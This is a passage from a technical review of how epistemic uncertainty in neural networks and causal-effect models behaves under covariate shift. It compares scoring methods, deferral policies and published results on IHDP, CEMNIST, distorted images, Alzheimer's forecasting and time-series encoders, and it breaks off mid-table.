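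He first confirmed the effect for explicit groups. With 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, larger groups had less mutual information on images of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly fell. He then trained single networks of increasing width on MNIST. As width increased, accuracy stayed stable, but the mutual information among networks of the same width fell on both digits and other images. Yet the AUROC for separating digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly. The level of epistemic uncertainty can therefore collapse while its ranking of inputs remains useful. A threshold chosen on a small network could miss nearly every unfamiliar input on a larger one, even though a new threshold would work.

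Kirsch notes that other factors could explain the results on wide networks. Width alone does not seem to keep uncertainty from rising, since the infinitely wide networks of Foong and colleagues kept their uncertainty in the gap under exact inference. To recover epistemic uncertainty, Kirsch splits a trained network into smaller sub-models and measures how much they disagree. This worked in both simple networks and large image models.

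*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes changing the training instead, by adding a loss designed to make epistemic uncertainty fall as the training set grows. The resulting "conflictual" ensembles showed this decrease without losing performance. Unexpectedly, the loss also made uncertainty rise with model size, as it should. The experiments cover only simple fully connected classifiers, and the paper does not explain why uncertainty collapses in larger ones.

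Pretraining may add to the problem. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) added label noise to training data to test whether estimates of epistemic uncertainty would wrongly respond to it. When they trained a whole Bayesian network from scratch, their own measure was less sensitive to the noise than mutual information. When they started from a pretrained network, both measures became much worse at separating noise from lack of knowledge. Across their experiments, the approximation to the posterior affected uncertainty at least as much as the choice of measure.

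They also show that variance can hide disagreement about rare classes. If the average predicted probability of a class is $\mu$, the variance of the predictions cannot exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is about 0.01 when $\mu=0.01$. If half the networks predict 0 and half predict 0.02, the variance is 0.0001, the same as if half predicted 0.49 and half 0.51. Toure and Stephens therefore divide the variance by $2\mu$, which gives the rare class a score of 0.005 and the common one a score of 0.0001. A shift that makes a rare disease more likely could produce this kind of disagreement about a rare class, and variance alone would barely reflect it.

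### Evidential networks

Evidential methods try to avoid the cost of an ensemble by training one network to predict the disagreement directly. For a classification with $K$ classes, the network outputs $K$ positive numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, which define a Dirichlet distribution over the possible class probabilities. With $S=\sum_k\alpha_k$, the average probability of class $k$ is $\mu_k=\alpha_k/S$, and its variance is

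$$\frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{S+1}.$$

The sum $S$ acts like a count of relevant cases. With two equally likely classes, the variance is 0.083 when $S=2$ and 0.001 when $S=200$.

A Gaussian process computes its variance from the positions of the training cases, whereas an evidential network must learn $S$ as another output. Ordinary training data contain no unfamiliar inputs that would train the network to make $S$ small, so its value on such inputs depends on how the network extrapolates. Feature collapse can also affect $S$, because the network computes it from the same features as its predictions. Toure and Stephens add that the Dirichlet form is a strong assumption about how the class probabilities vary. An evidential estimate therefore needs the same tests on shifted data as any other. Because it comes from a single network, it does not measure disagreement between fitted models.

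## How to score the test, and what IHDP showed

A test of whether epistemic uncertainty rises under covariate shift needs separate scores for whether average uncertainty rises, whether individual shifted cases stand out, and whether uncertainty is high where errors are large.

### One score for each question

Let $u_i$ be the epistemic uncertainty for test unit $i$, $S$ the set of shifted units and $F$ the set of familiar ones. The ratio of mean uncertainty answers the question about averages:

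$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}u_j}{\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}u_i}.$$

For individual cases, the AUROC counts the pairs in which the shifted unit has the higher uncertainty:

$$A=\frac{1}{|S|\,|F|}\sum_{j\in S}\sum_{i\in F}\Big(\mathbf 1[u_j>u_i]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[u_j=u_i]\Big).$$

The question about errors needs the true effects $\tau(x_i)$. One defers the share $r$ of units with the highest uncertainty and computes the root mean squared error over the set $K_r$ of units that remain:

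$$E(r)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|K_r|}\sum_{i\in K_r}\big(\hat\tau(x_i)-\tau(x_i)\big)^2}.$$

This is the square root of PEHE for the kept units. As an example of how far the three scores can disagree, the table lists eight test units in order of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty | Group | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | familiar | 1 |
| 0.3 | familiar | 1 |
| 0.4 | shifted | 9 |
| 0.5 | familiar | 1 |
| 0.6 | familiar | 1 |
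| 0.7 | shifted | 1 |
| 0.9 | shifted | 1 |
| 1.0 | shifted | 1 |

The mean uncertainty is 0.75 for the shifted units and 0.40 for the familiar ones, a ratio of 1.9. The shifted unit has the higher uncertainty in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. By both scores, uncertainty responds well to the shift. But deferring the most uncertain half raises the root error from 1.41 to 1.73, because it removes four accurate predictions and keeps the only bad one.

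If the shifted units with uncertainties of 0.4 and 1.0 exchanged their errors, deferring half of the units would lower the root error to 1, but the ratio and the AUROC would stay the same because they do not use the errors.

The result also depends on the deferral rate.

| Units deferred | Root error of the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 1.41 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.53 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.73 |
| 5 of 8 | 1.91 |
| 6 of 8 | 1.00 |

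An experimenter who reported only the result for six deferred units would conclude that the uncertainty works perfectly, so it is better to report the whole curve.

Deferral can also succeed when uncertainty does not change under the shift. Suppose the familiar and the shifted units have the same uncertainties, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the same squared errors, 1, 1, 9 and 9. The ratio is 1 and the AUROC is 0.5, yet deferring the most uncertain half lowers the root mean squared error from 2.24 to 1.

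Random deferral is the natural baseline, since on average it leaves the mean squared error unchanged at every rate. The best possible policy would defer the units with the largest actual errors. One can place an uncertainty estimate on a scale between the two:

$$G(r)=\frac{E_{\text{random}}^2-E^2(r)}{E_{\text{random}}^2-E_{\text{best}}^2(r)}.$$

$G$ is 1 when the most uncertain units have the largest errors, and 0 when deferring by uncertainty does no better than chance. In the first example, with half of the units deferred, the mean squared error is 2 under random deferral, 1 under the best policy and 3 under the uncertainty policy, so $G$ is −1.

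### Four ways to decide what to defer

Jesson and colleagues judged uncertainty by the results of deferral. Jesson's doctoral thesis, *Structural and Statistical Uncertainty in Observational Causal Machine Learning at Scale* (2023), describes the four policies they compared. The epistemic policy estimates each unit's treatment effect many times, each time with a new random sample of the network's weights from MC dropout, and defers the unit if the variance of these estimates exceeds a threshold. Two policies use the estimated propensity score instead. "Propensity quantiles" keeps the units whose scores lie between two limits, which the experimenter sets to keep the desired share of units. "Propensity trimming" sets the limits using published guidelines from Caliendo and Kopeinig. The fourth policy defers at random.

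All the thresholds come from the training data, because a clinic that makes recommendations one patient at a time may not have a large test set. If the desired deferral rate is 50 per cent, the epistemic threshold is the median uncertainty among training cases, but more than half of the test cases can be above it. In the example of eight units, suppose the training cases have the same uncertainties as the familiar units. A threshold of 0.4 then defers half of the training cases but five of the eight test units, two familiar and three shifted.

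The share of shifted cases whose uncertainty exceeds a training threshold therefore directly measures the rise, but the published tables give only the target deferral rate. The comparison with random deferral is still fair because random deferral has the same average error at every rate. Comparisons between models are less certain because a model whose uncertainty rises more may also have deferred more cases.

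Jesson also describes a policy that uses total uncertainty, which combines the epistemic and aleatoric parts. A reviewer of the paper by Jesson and colleagues said this policy appeared to behave very similarly to the epistemic one. The two can differ little on IHDP because the noise has a variance of 1 for every child. A model that has learned this adds the same constant to every child's uncertainty, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

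Besides PEHE, Jesson and his co-authors measured how often the treatment recommendation was wrong. The rule recommends treatment if the estimated effect is positive and no treatment if it is negative. A wrong recommendation counts as 1, and a correct recommendation or a deferral counts as 0. A policy that deferred everyone would therefore have no errors, so the measure can only compare policies at the same deferral rate. They varied that rate from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five points.

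### CEMNIST, where the propensity score misleads

Jesson and colleagues built the CEMNIST dataset from MNIST's handwritten digits to test deferral where overlap fails. Each image is a "patient", the digit determines the effect of treatment, and the outcomes contain no noise. The table converts the published probabilities into expected counts for a sample of 1,800 images.

| Digit | Treated | Untreated | True effect |
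|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 800 | −1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Each other odd digit | 50 | 50 | −1 |
| Each other even digit | 50 | 50 | 1 |

A model's epistemic uncertainty about the treatment effect should be lowest for nines, because the treated and untreated groups each contain more nines than any other digit found in both. The model cannot learn the effect for twos from the data, because every two is treated.

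The propensity score ranks the digits differently. Only a ninth of the nines receive treatment, so nines have a low score even though many of them are treated. Jesson writes that an analyst who plotted the estimated scores and followed the trimming guidelines could reasonably choose limits of about 0.05 and 0.75. The upper limit correctly removes the twos, but the lower limit starts to remove nines, and the policy can then do worse than random deferral. The score measures the proportion of similar cases that received treatment, while the accuracy of an estimate depends on how many did.

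With half of the images deferred, the five kinds of neural network tested had root errors of 0.2 or 0.3 under both random deferral and propensity trimming. Under the epistemic policy, the error was 0.1 for one kind and 0.0 for the other four.

This is a good result, but deferring half of the images is a lenient test. Twos make up one image in 18. If a network's estimates were wrong by 1 for every two and exactly right for every other digit, its root error would be

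$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{18}\times1^2}\approx0.24,$$

which is about what the networks had. To bring that error to zero, the policy only needs to place the twos somewhere in the more uncertain half. In the sample of 1,800, it could keep 900 other images and defer the 100 twos with the remaining 800. If the twos were the least uncertain of the deferred images, the AUROC for separating them from the other digits would be only $900/1700$, or 0.53. The curve over all deferral rates is stronger evidence. For the T-learner, which fits a separate network to each treatment group, the epistemic policy led to significantly fewer wrong recommendations than the other policies.

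BART's root error was 2.1 under random deferral and 2.0 under the epistemic policy. Every true effect is 1 or −1, so estimating zero for every image would give an error of 1. BART's estimates were so poor that we can learn little about its uncertainty from this test.

### Errors on shifted IHDP

In shifted IHDP, about half of the test children belong to the group missing from training, so Jesson reports PEHE at a deferral rate of 50 per cent. Van Amersfoort and colleagues later added three methods to the comparison: an ensemble of five TARNets, their own model DUE, and DKLITE, which combines a Gaussian process with an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input).

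The table gives the root error for the kept children, averaged over 1,000 trials. The T-learner, TARNet, CFR-MMD, Dragonnet and CEVAE all use MC dropout. CFR-MMD is a variant of TARNet with a penalty that makes the features of treated and untreated units more alike, and Dragonnet is a variant that also predicts the treatment. CEVAE is designed to infer hidden confounders from the recorded covariates. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded errors.

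| Model | Random | Propensity trimming | Epistemic | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 31% |
| T-learner | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 43% |
| TARNet | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 45% |
| CFR-MMD | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Dragonnet | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 46% |
| CEVAE | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 32% |
| DKLITE | 2.6 | – | 1.8 | 0.8 | 31% |
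| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.74 | – | 1.19 | 0.55 | 32% |
| DUE | 1.63 | – | 1.05 | 0.58 | 36% |

The epistemic policy beat random deferral for every model. Propensity trimming lowered the error by at most 0.2. It is poorly suited to this shift because the propensity score is the share of cases at $x$ that are treated, which does not depend on how common $x$ is. If a type of child is missing from both the treated and untreated groups, the propensity model may still extrapolate to an ordinary score such as 0.3, and the policy then keeps the child.

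On shifted IHDP, DUE had the lowest error both before and after deferral, but deferral reduced its error by less than it did for the T-learner, TARNet or Dragonnet with MC dropout, in both absolute and relative terms. At least in this test, DUE's lead over those three therefore comes from more accurate effect estimates. The gains from deferral do not support van Amersfoort and colleagues' conclusion that DUE's uncertainty estimates suit deferral better than those of the other methods.

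But a small gain does not prove that an uncertainty estimate is poor. If a model had an error of 1 for every child, deferral could not reduce its error, no matter how good its uncertainty estimates were. Comparing the rankings themselves requires the error under the best possible deferral, as in $G(r)$, which the tables do not include. Someone choosing a system would care more about the error after deferral, and by that measure DUE is ahead.

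Differences between rows are also very noisy. TARNet's error of 2.2 under random deferral has a standard error of 0.3 over 1,000 trials, which implies a standard deviation between trials of about 9. A few simulations with very large effects probably account for much of the average. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also took the figures for BART, TARNet and CEVAE from the earlier paper and ran the other methods themselves. Comparing policies within a row is safer because the model is the same.

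Van Amersfoort and colleagues also plot the estimated effects with 95 per cent intervals for one randomly chosen run. They point out that TARNet's intervals missed the true effect twice. If the plot shows all 75 test children, two misses are no sign of overconfidence, since correct 95 per cent intervals would miss about four.

### Where the improvement comes from

The results for unaltered IHDP and for ACIC 2016 use a deferral rate of 10 per cent.

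| Model | IHDP, random | IHDP, epistemic | Relative gain | ACIC, random | ACIC, epistemic | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1.9 | 1.6 | 16% | 1.3 | 0.9 | 31% |
| T-learner | 1.0 | 0.7 | 30% | 2.1 | 1.5 | 29% |
| TARNet | 1.1 | 0.8 | 27% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 33% |
| CFR-MMD | 1.3 | 0.9 | 31% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 26% |
| Dragonnet | 1.5 | 1.1 | 27% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 32% |
| CEVAE | 1.8 | 1.5 | 17% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 12% |
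| DKLITE | 1.74 | 1.34 | 23% | – | – | – |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.14 | 0.76 | 33% | – | – | – |
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 47% | – | – | – |

Errors under random deferral can be compared between the two versions of IHDP despite their different deferral rates, and the models are less accurate in the shifted version. TARNet's error doubled from 1.1 to 2.2, DUE's rose from 0.91 to 1.63, and BART's rose from 1.9 to 2.6. Unfamiliar children are one cause, but the halved training set and the hidden marital-status column also contribute.

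The gains from deferral are not comparable in this way, because the policy deferred five times as many children in the shifted version of IHDP as in the unaltered one. TARNet's gain was 27 per cent on unaltered IHDP and 45 per cent on the shifted version, but deferring half the children in unaltered IHDP might have produced a gain of 45 per cent or more without any shift. Jesson plots the rate of wrong recommendations at every deferral rate for both versions, and the epistemic policy is clearly better than random deferral in both. Those curves also measure errors, so they cannot show whether uncertainty rose.

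The gains on unaltered IHDP show that uncertainty ranks errors well even when no group is missing. DUE's error fell by 47 per cent when it deferred about eight of the 75 test children. This is probably because Hill's exponential surface is steep for the few children with very high untreated means, who tend to have both the largest errors and the largest uncertainties. Deferring them would also lower the error in shifted IHDP, whether or not their mothers were married.

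Two different accounts therefore fit the same figures. TARNet's root errors of 2.2 and 1.2, for example, correspond to mean squared errors of 4.84 and 1.44. The policy might have deferred exactly the children of unmarried mothers, in which case their mean squared error would be 8.24 and the AUROC would be 1. Or the two groups might have had the same errors and uncertainties, with a mean squared error of 8.24 in the more uncertain half of each group and 1.44 in the other half. The AUROC would then be 0.5.

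The separation of the groups cannot explain everything, because the visible covariates predict marital status only moderately well. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the mean squared errors for children of unmarried and married mothers, with $m_0\ge m_1$ and groups of equal size. Let $q\le\tfrac12$ be the share of unmarried mothers' children among those kept. If uncertainty carried no information about errors within a group, the mean squared error after deferral would be

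$$(1-q)\,m_1+q\,m_0\;\ge\;q\,(m_0+m_1)=2q\,E_{\text{random}}^2.$$

The root error could then not fall below $\sqrt{2q}$ times its value under random deferral. A policy that deferred exactly half of the children and identified the missing group with the logistic regression's accuracy of 0.75 would have $q=0.25$, so it could reduce the root error by at most 29 per cent. A larger reduction is possible if the training threshold defers more than half. With the threshold at the median for children of married mothers, the normal approximation used earlier for the AUROC gives $q\approx0.15$ and a maximum reduction of about 45 per cent.

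A policy would reach either limit only if the model made no errors for children of married mothers. The T-learner, TARNet and Dragonnet, with gains of 43 to 46 per cent, had root errors of 1.0 to 1.5 even on unaltered IHDP, where they had more training data. So ranking within the groups very probably contributed to their gains, unless another function of the visible covariates separates the groups much better than logistic regression does.

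The published results show that epistemic uncertainty ranks errors in a test set that mixes familiar and unfamiliar children, but not how much higher the uncertainty is for the unfamiliar ones.

### Related tests on IHDP

Jesson also tested uncertainty in active learning, using DUE on IHDP over 200 random starts. The model had every child's covariates and treatment, and it selected which child's outcome to reveal next.

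The variance of the effect is a poor guide to this choice because the treatments are already fixed. Suppose that two treated children both have an effect variance of 5.005. For one child, a variance of 5 comes from the expected outcome with treatment and 0.005 from the outcome without it. For the other child it is the reverse. Revealing an outcome with treatment can reduce the uncertainty greatly for the first child and hardly at all for the second. One of the scores in the thesis therefore multiplies the variance of the effect by

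$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\mu^t_\theta(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\mu^{1-t}_\theta(x)]},$$

where $t$ is the treatment that the child received. The factor is 1,000 for the child whose uncertainty the new outcome can reduce and 0.001 for the other. Scores that targeted reducible uncertainty in this way led to significantly lower errors than choosing children at random or by propensity score. This supports the view that the uncertainty locates missing data, although again the evidence consists of errors.

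Another experiment in the thesis shows where epistemic uncertainty is not enough. It uses a version of IHDP with one hidden confounder and compares several deferral policies by their rate of wrong recommendations. One policy uses epistemic uncertainty. Another uses only an allowance for hidden confounding, which is the range of effects possible if a hidden variable influenced treatment up to some assumed strength. A third combines the two. Jesson concludes that all these sources of ignorance matter on this dataset.

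### Measuring the rise directly

The result tables in Jesson's thesis and the DUE paper give errors after deferral but no average uncertainty for either group of children. The code for both is public, so an experimenter could calculate these averages with the existing methods. In each trial, the program would save the variance of the estimated effect for every test child, along with the mother's marital status from the original data.

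One can use these values to compute the ratio of mean uncertainty and the AUROC within each trial. The same calculation for a control model, with treatment groups of matching size, shows how much of the difference exists without any shift. The deferral error should be reported separately for children of married and unmarried mothers to show how much of the gain comes from ranking within the groups. Results should also be averaged separately for the trials with pure covariate shift, in which marital status has a coefficient of zero.

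One trial is too small to settle much. With 39 familiar and 36 shifted children, and no real difference between them, the AUROC has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{39+36+1}{12\times39\times36}}\approx0.07,$$

so values between about 0.37 and 0.63 are compatible with chance. Averaging over 1,000 trials makes the estimate much more precise for these 747 children. It does not make it equally precise for other children, because every trial draws its test set from the same 747.

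## Results on images, text, time series and clinical data

Ovadia and colleagues compared uncertainty methods under shift on newsgroup posts, online advertisements and distorted images, in what they believed was the first large comparison of this kind. Their study compares uncertainty with observed mistakes, which the IHDP tests do not do.

### Total uncertainty and calibration

The comparison covers seven methods. The baseline is an ordinary network, whose confidence is its highest class probability. Temperature scaling divides the network's class scores by a constant $T$, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. The other five methods average predictions over several networks or several versions of one network. They are an ensemble of ten networks, MC dropout, mean-field variational inference, and two variants that need less computation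 because they apply dropout or mean-field inference only near the last layer.

One of the main scores is the expected calibration error. It sorts the $n$ predictions into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$. Under shift, this score measures whether uncertainty rises enough. If accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent and average confidence falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the model has become more uncertain, but its calibration error is now at least 0.20.

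Accuracy and the quality of uncertainty both fell as the shift grew, with every method tested. Good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the scores for every input by the same constant $T$, so it cannot adjust for unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of two classes differ by 4, an ordinary network has a confidence of 0.98. With $T=2$, the difference becomes 2 and the confidence 0.88, whether or not the input is familiar. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities under shift than the unscaled network.

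On photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all the methods had similarly low calibration errors under mild distortion, but ensembles had the lowest under strong distortion. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles did better only because ten networks have more parameters than one. Doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks did not improve their accuracy or calibration at medium and strong distortion, so size alone does not explain the advantage. Five networks gave most of the benefit, and larger ensembles helped a little more.

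The methods ranked differently on handwritten digits. Mean-field inference had the lowest accuracy on normal digits but gave the best probabilities on strongly shifted ones. The researchers struggled to get it to work on ImageNet or with their text model, so a test on digits alone would have favoured a method that does not scale well. When they showed the digit classifiers images from a different dataset, most methods gave confident answers.

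On newsgroup posts, only ensembles had consistently higher entropy for the topics left out of training. Temperature scaling hardly raised the entropy. On the advertising data, ensembles gave the best probabilities until about 60 per cent of the categorical values had changed, after which MC dropout did better.

These results concern total uncertainty. In a single ordinary network, total uncertainty has no epistemic part, yet the network's entropy can rise on a blurred photograph. Ensembles may do better because averaging their members' predictions adds the members' disagreement to the total, but the calibration scores do not measure that disagreement separately.

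### Where the average rises

Later studies report epistemic uncertainty separately. In *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) study models that choose which features to collect for each case, up to a set limit. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the difference between a main model's predictions and those of auxiliary models trained from different random starts or on resampled data. To create a shift, they add random noise to half of the features in the test set. The table gives averages over their tabular datasets for two models that may collect up to 70 per cent of the features.

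| Standard deviation of the noise | Tree, accuracy | Tree, epistemic | Network, accuracy | Network, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.045 | 0.78 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.047 | 0.78 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.051 | 0.76 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.059 | 0.70 | 0.020 |
| 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.068 | 0.60 | 0.038 |

Epistemic uncertainty rises at every step. The training set stays the same, so a smaller sample cannot be the cause. But the size of the rise is a poor guide to how much performance drops. The two models lost similar amounts of accuracy, 20 and 18 percentage points, while epistemic uncertainty grew by a factor of 1.5 for the tree and 2.9 for the network. The network's probabilities also became much less reliable despite this larger rise in uncertainty, with expected calibration error increasing from 0.08 to 0.32.

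Much of the lost accuracy comes from concept shift. As with the replaced values in the advertising data, the outcome still depends on the original feature, and the model receives the altered one. For a standard normal feature with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average original value behind an observed value $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{\text{original}}\mid x]=\frac{x}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

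With $\sigma=2$, an observed value of 2 corresponds on average to an original value of 0.4. The noise also spreads the feature out, so that about 37 per cent of the noisy values are more than two units from the average, compared with 5 per cent of the original ones. This wider spread is covariate shift, and it is the effect of the noise that can make models disagree.

*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* tests a model under a natural shift, from the ADNI cohort to OASIS-3. The model predicts the diagnosis at the next visit and simulates five years of clinical ratings, test scores and brain volume. Its uncertainty comes from five models, each trained on a different bootstrap sample (a random sample of the training data drawn with replacement). Differences between these models reflect variation between samples of data as well as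 between training runs. The researchers chose this design because, of those they tried, it made the models' internal features differ the most.

Average epistemic uncertainty about the clinical rating of dementia was 1.34 times as high in OASIS-3 as in ADNI, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.883 in ADNI to 0.749 in OASIS-3. However, the researchers report that OASIS-3 has more people with established dementia, and the model was already more uncertain about such patients in ADNI. The table gives standard deviations for the clinical rating of dementia.

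| Diagnosis in ADNI | Test records | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 333 | 0.583 | 0.123 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 420 | 0.901 | 0.600 |
| Dementia | 121 | 1.285 | 0.959 |

A change in the mix of patients could therefore raise the average even if every patient in OASIS-3 resembled someone in ADNI. If the share with dementia rose from 14 to 42 per cent and nothing else changed, average epistemic uncertainty would rise by the observed factor of 1.34. But aleatoric uncertainty would then rise by 18 per cent, not the observed 6. A dementia share of 23 per cent would match the aleatoric rise and raise epistemic uncertainty by 12 per cent. By this estimate, the mix of patients explains about a third of the 34 per cent rise in epistemic uncertainty. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the ratios compare standard deviations, and because the epistemic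 values in the table average 0.47, whereas the paper gives 0.275 for all test records.

OASIS-3 also lacks six of the model's inputs, all cognitive test scores, which the researchers filled in with ADNI averages. They argue that this makes the measured rise a lower bound, because the filled-in values do not vary between patients. But it could also inflate the rise, because severe dementia with average test scores is an unlikely combination and might make the models disagree more. Filling in the scores also hides information about the outcome, much as deleting marital status does in shifted IHDP.

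Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, measured how epistemic uncertainty responds to shifts between more distant kinds of data. They trained Bayesian encoders, networks that turn a stretch of a time series into a list of features, on sources such as sound recordings, torque measurements and the oil temperature of electrical transformers. For each encoder, they drew several sets of weights and measured how much the features varied between draws. They divided this variation by its value on the encoder's own training source, so a ratio above 1 means higher uncertainty than on that source.

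Across eight domains, the ratio generally rose with the distance between the new data and the source. Some more distant domains had lower ratios than nearer ones, and the sound encoder's uncertainty levelled off sooner than the others'. Where the order reverses, the error could be in the distance measure as easily as in the uncertainty. Toure and colleagues compute the distance from eight summary statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, three percentiles and three autocorrelations, which measure how strongly values separated by a fixed delay resemble each other. A series that rises slowly and drops suddenly has nearly the same eight statistics when played backwards, so the distance between the two versions is small, even though an encoder may never have seen a sudden rise followed by a slow decline.

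### Whether individual cases stand out

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tested individual photographs of faces, each labelled by ten people who chose among eight emotions. The labellers' disagreement gives an outside check on aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble is five separately fine-tuned copies of DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels. Inoshita and Ueno measured how well epistemic uncertainty separates distorted faces from the originals.

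At the highest severity, the AUROC averaged 0.699 over five distortions but varied widely between them. The confidence of a single network reached 0.663 on the same task.

| Distortion at the highest severity | Epistemic AUROC minus confidence AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | +0.111 |
| Gaussian noise | +0.077 |
| Blur | +0.034 |
| Brightness | +0.002 |
| Covering the centre of the face | −0.042 |

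The failure on covered faces may occur because the networks all make similar low-confidence predictions. If all five give "neutral" a probability of 0.4 and spread the rest in the same way, confidence is low but mutual information is zero. The epistemic AUROC averaged only 0.588 over eleven distortions and was 0.504 for elastic deformation.

Aleatoric uncertainty detected the distortions almost as well as epistemic uncertainty, with an average AUROC of 0.587 against 0.599. This agrees with a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in which the two kinds of uncertainty were highly correlated and aleatoric scores detected out-of-distribution images better than epistemic ones. Aldomà and colleagues cite these findings. In their own experiment, house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many familiar photographs.

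Familiar faces can cause the same difficulty. Epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.586 with disagreement among the human labellers, though this kind of ambiguity is supposed to be aleatoric. When Inoshita and Ueno set a threshold that rejected 70 per cent of the distorted images, it kept only 18 per cent of the ambiguous undistorted faces, whereas rejecting images at random at the same rate would have kept 30 per cent. Ambiguous undistorted faces therefore tended to have higher epistemic uncertainty than distorted ones. A single network's confidence did even worse, keeping 9.8 per cent of the ambiguous faces.

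A natural shift was harder to detect than most distortions. On RAF-DB, another collection of faces, the AUROC was 0.538. Inoshita and Ueno consider this selectivity desirable because a statistical distance between the two collections was less than half the distance produced by strong noise. But accuracy fell from 0.857 on the original test set to about 0.71 on RAF-DB, so the shift was not harmless. Part of the loss may come from concept shift, because different people labelled the two collections and the researchers had to map RAF-DB's seven categories onto their own eight.

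In the face experiments, Inoshita and Ueno first kept DINOv2, a large pretrained model, fixed and sampled only the weights of a final classifier. The epistemic estimates did not respond to shift. Ovadia and colleagues had found something similar in smaller networks, where dropout near the last layer gave less uncertainty on shifted data than dropout throughout the network. Feature collapse could explain both results, because versions of a model that share features can differ only in how they use them.

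### Whether uncertainty is high where the errors are

In the Alzheimer's study, epistemic uncertainty on OASIS-3 had a rank correlation of 0.318 with the size of the error in the predicted diagnosis. The 30 per cent of records with the highest uncertainty contained about 61 per cent of the misclassified cases. If a quarter of all predictions were wrong, the error rate would be about 51 per cent among these records and 14 per cent among the rest. That difference is useful, but nearly two fifths of the errors are still among the records with lower uncertainty.

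Other measures can identify errors better than epistemic uncertainty does. On the face data, the researchers ranked images by uncertainty and averaged the error rate of the retained images over different deferral rates. The average was 0.086 when they ranked by epistemic uncertainty and 0.073 when they ranked by a single network's confidence (lower is better). Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues also found, on tabular data without shift, that removing the cases with the highest total entropy improved accuracy faster than removing those with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

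This is expected when errors come partly from noise. Suppose two models both give a patient a 55 per cent chance of recovery. Epistemic uncertainty is zero because they agree, but if the probability is correct, a prediction of recovery will be wrong 45 per cent of the time. For another patient, the models predict 80 and 100 per cent. Epistemic uncertainty is now 0.11 bits, but if the average of 90 per cent is correct, the error rate is 10 per cent. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty would defer the second patient before the first. In the IHDP tests, the error is the distance from a noiseless true effect, so epistemic uncertainty is more likely to rank errors well.

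Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, measured how well uncertainty separates errors from correct answers on retinal images, where a network marks each pixel as blood vessel or background. The AUROC here is the probability that a wrongly marked pixel has higher uncertainty than a correctly marked one. On familiar images, it was 0.722 for MC dropout, 0.833 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.881 for test-time augmentation, which rotates and flips the image and measures how much one network's answers change.

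Maganti then applied the network, without retraining, to two other collections, which came from different equipment and patients. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true vessels, fell by 6.5 points. The uncertainty still ranked errors well, with an AUROC above 0.83, apparently with test-time augmentation.

The result is encouraging but provides little evidence about epistemic uncertainty as defined here. Test-time augmentation uses a single network, so it measures sensitivity to orientation instead of disagreement among models. The ranking also compares pixels, and errors in this task concentrate at vessel edges and thin tips, which are probably hard in any collection. An estimate that marked every vessel edge as uncertain could therefore score well on both old and new images without being higher on the new ones.

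In the time-series experiments, uncertainty tracked error on one task but not on another. For each of seven new datasets, Toure and colleagues selected the three encoders with the lowest uncertainty ratios and the three with the highest. On reconstructing the new series, the task the encoders were built for, the average squared error was 0.011 for the lowest-ratio encoders and 0.447 for the highest. When the researchers instead trained a forecasting model on the encoders' features, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.398 for the lowest and 0.404 for the highest. Four encoders chosen at random from the eight least uncertain had a forecasting error of 0.379, compared with 0.509 for four chosen at random from the whole collection. Low uncertainty therefore helped to make a shortlist for forecasting but did not identify the best encoders within it.

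### Why the results differ

The table arranges the main results by type of shift and by question.

| Test | Type of shift | Estimator | Average | Individual cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted photographs | Mostly covariate | Total uncertainty, seven methods | – | – | Calibration worsened for all, least for ensembles |
| Distorted faces | Mostly covariate | Epistemic, five fine-tuned networks | Rose with severity for most distortions | AUROC 0.699 at the highest severity | Ranked less well than by plain confidence |
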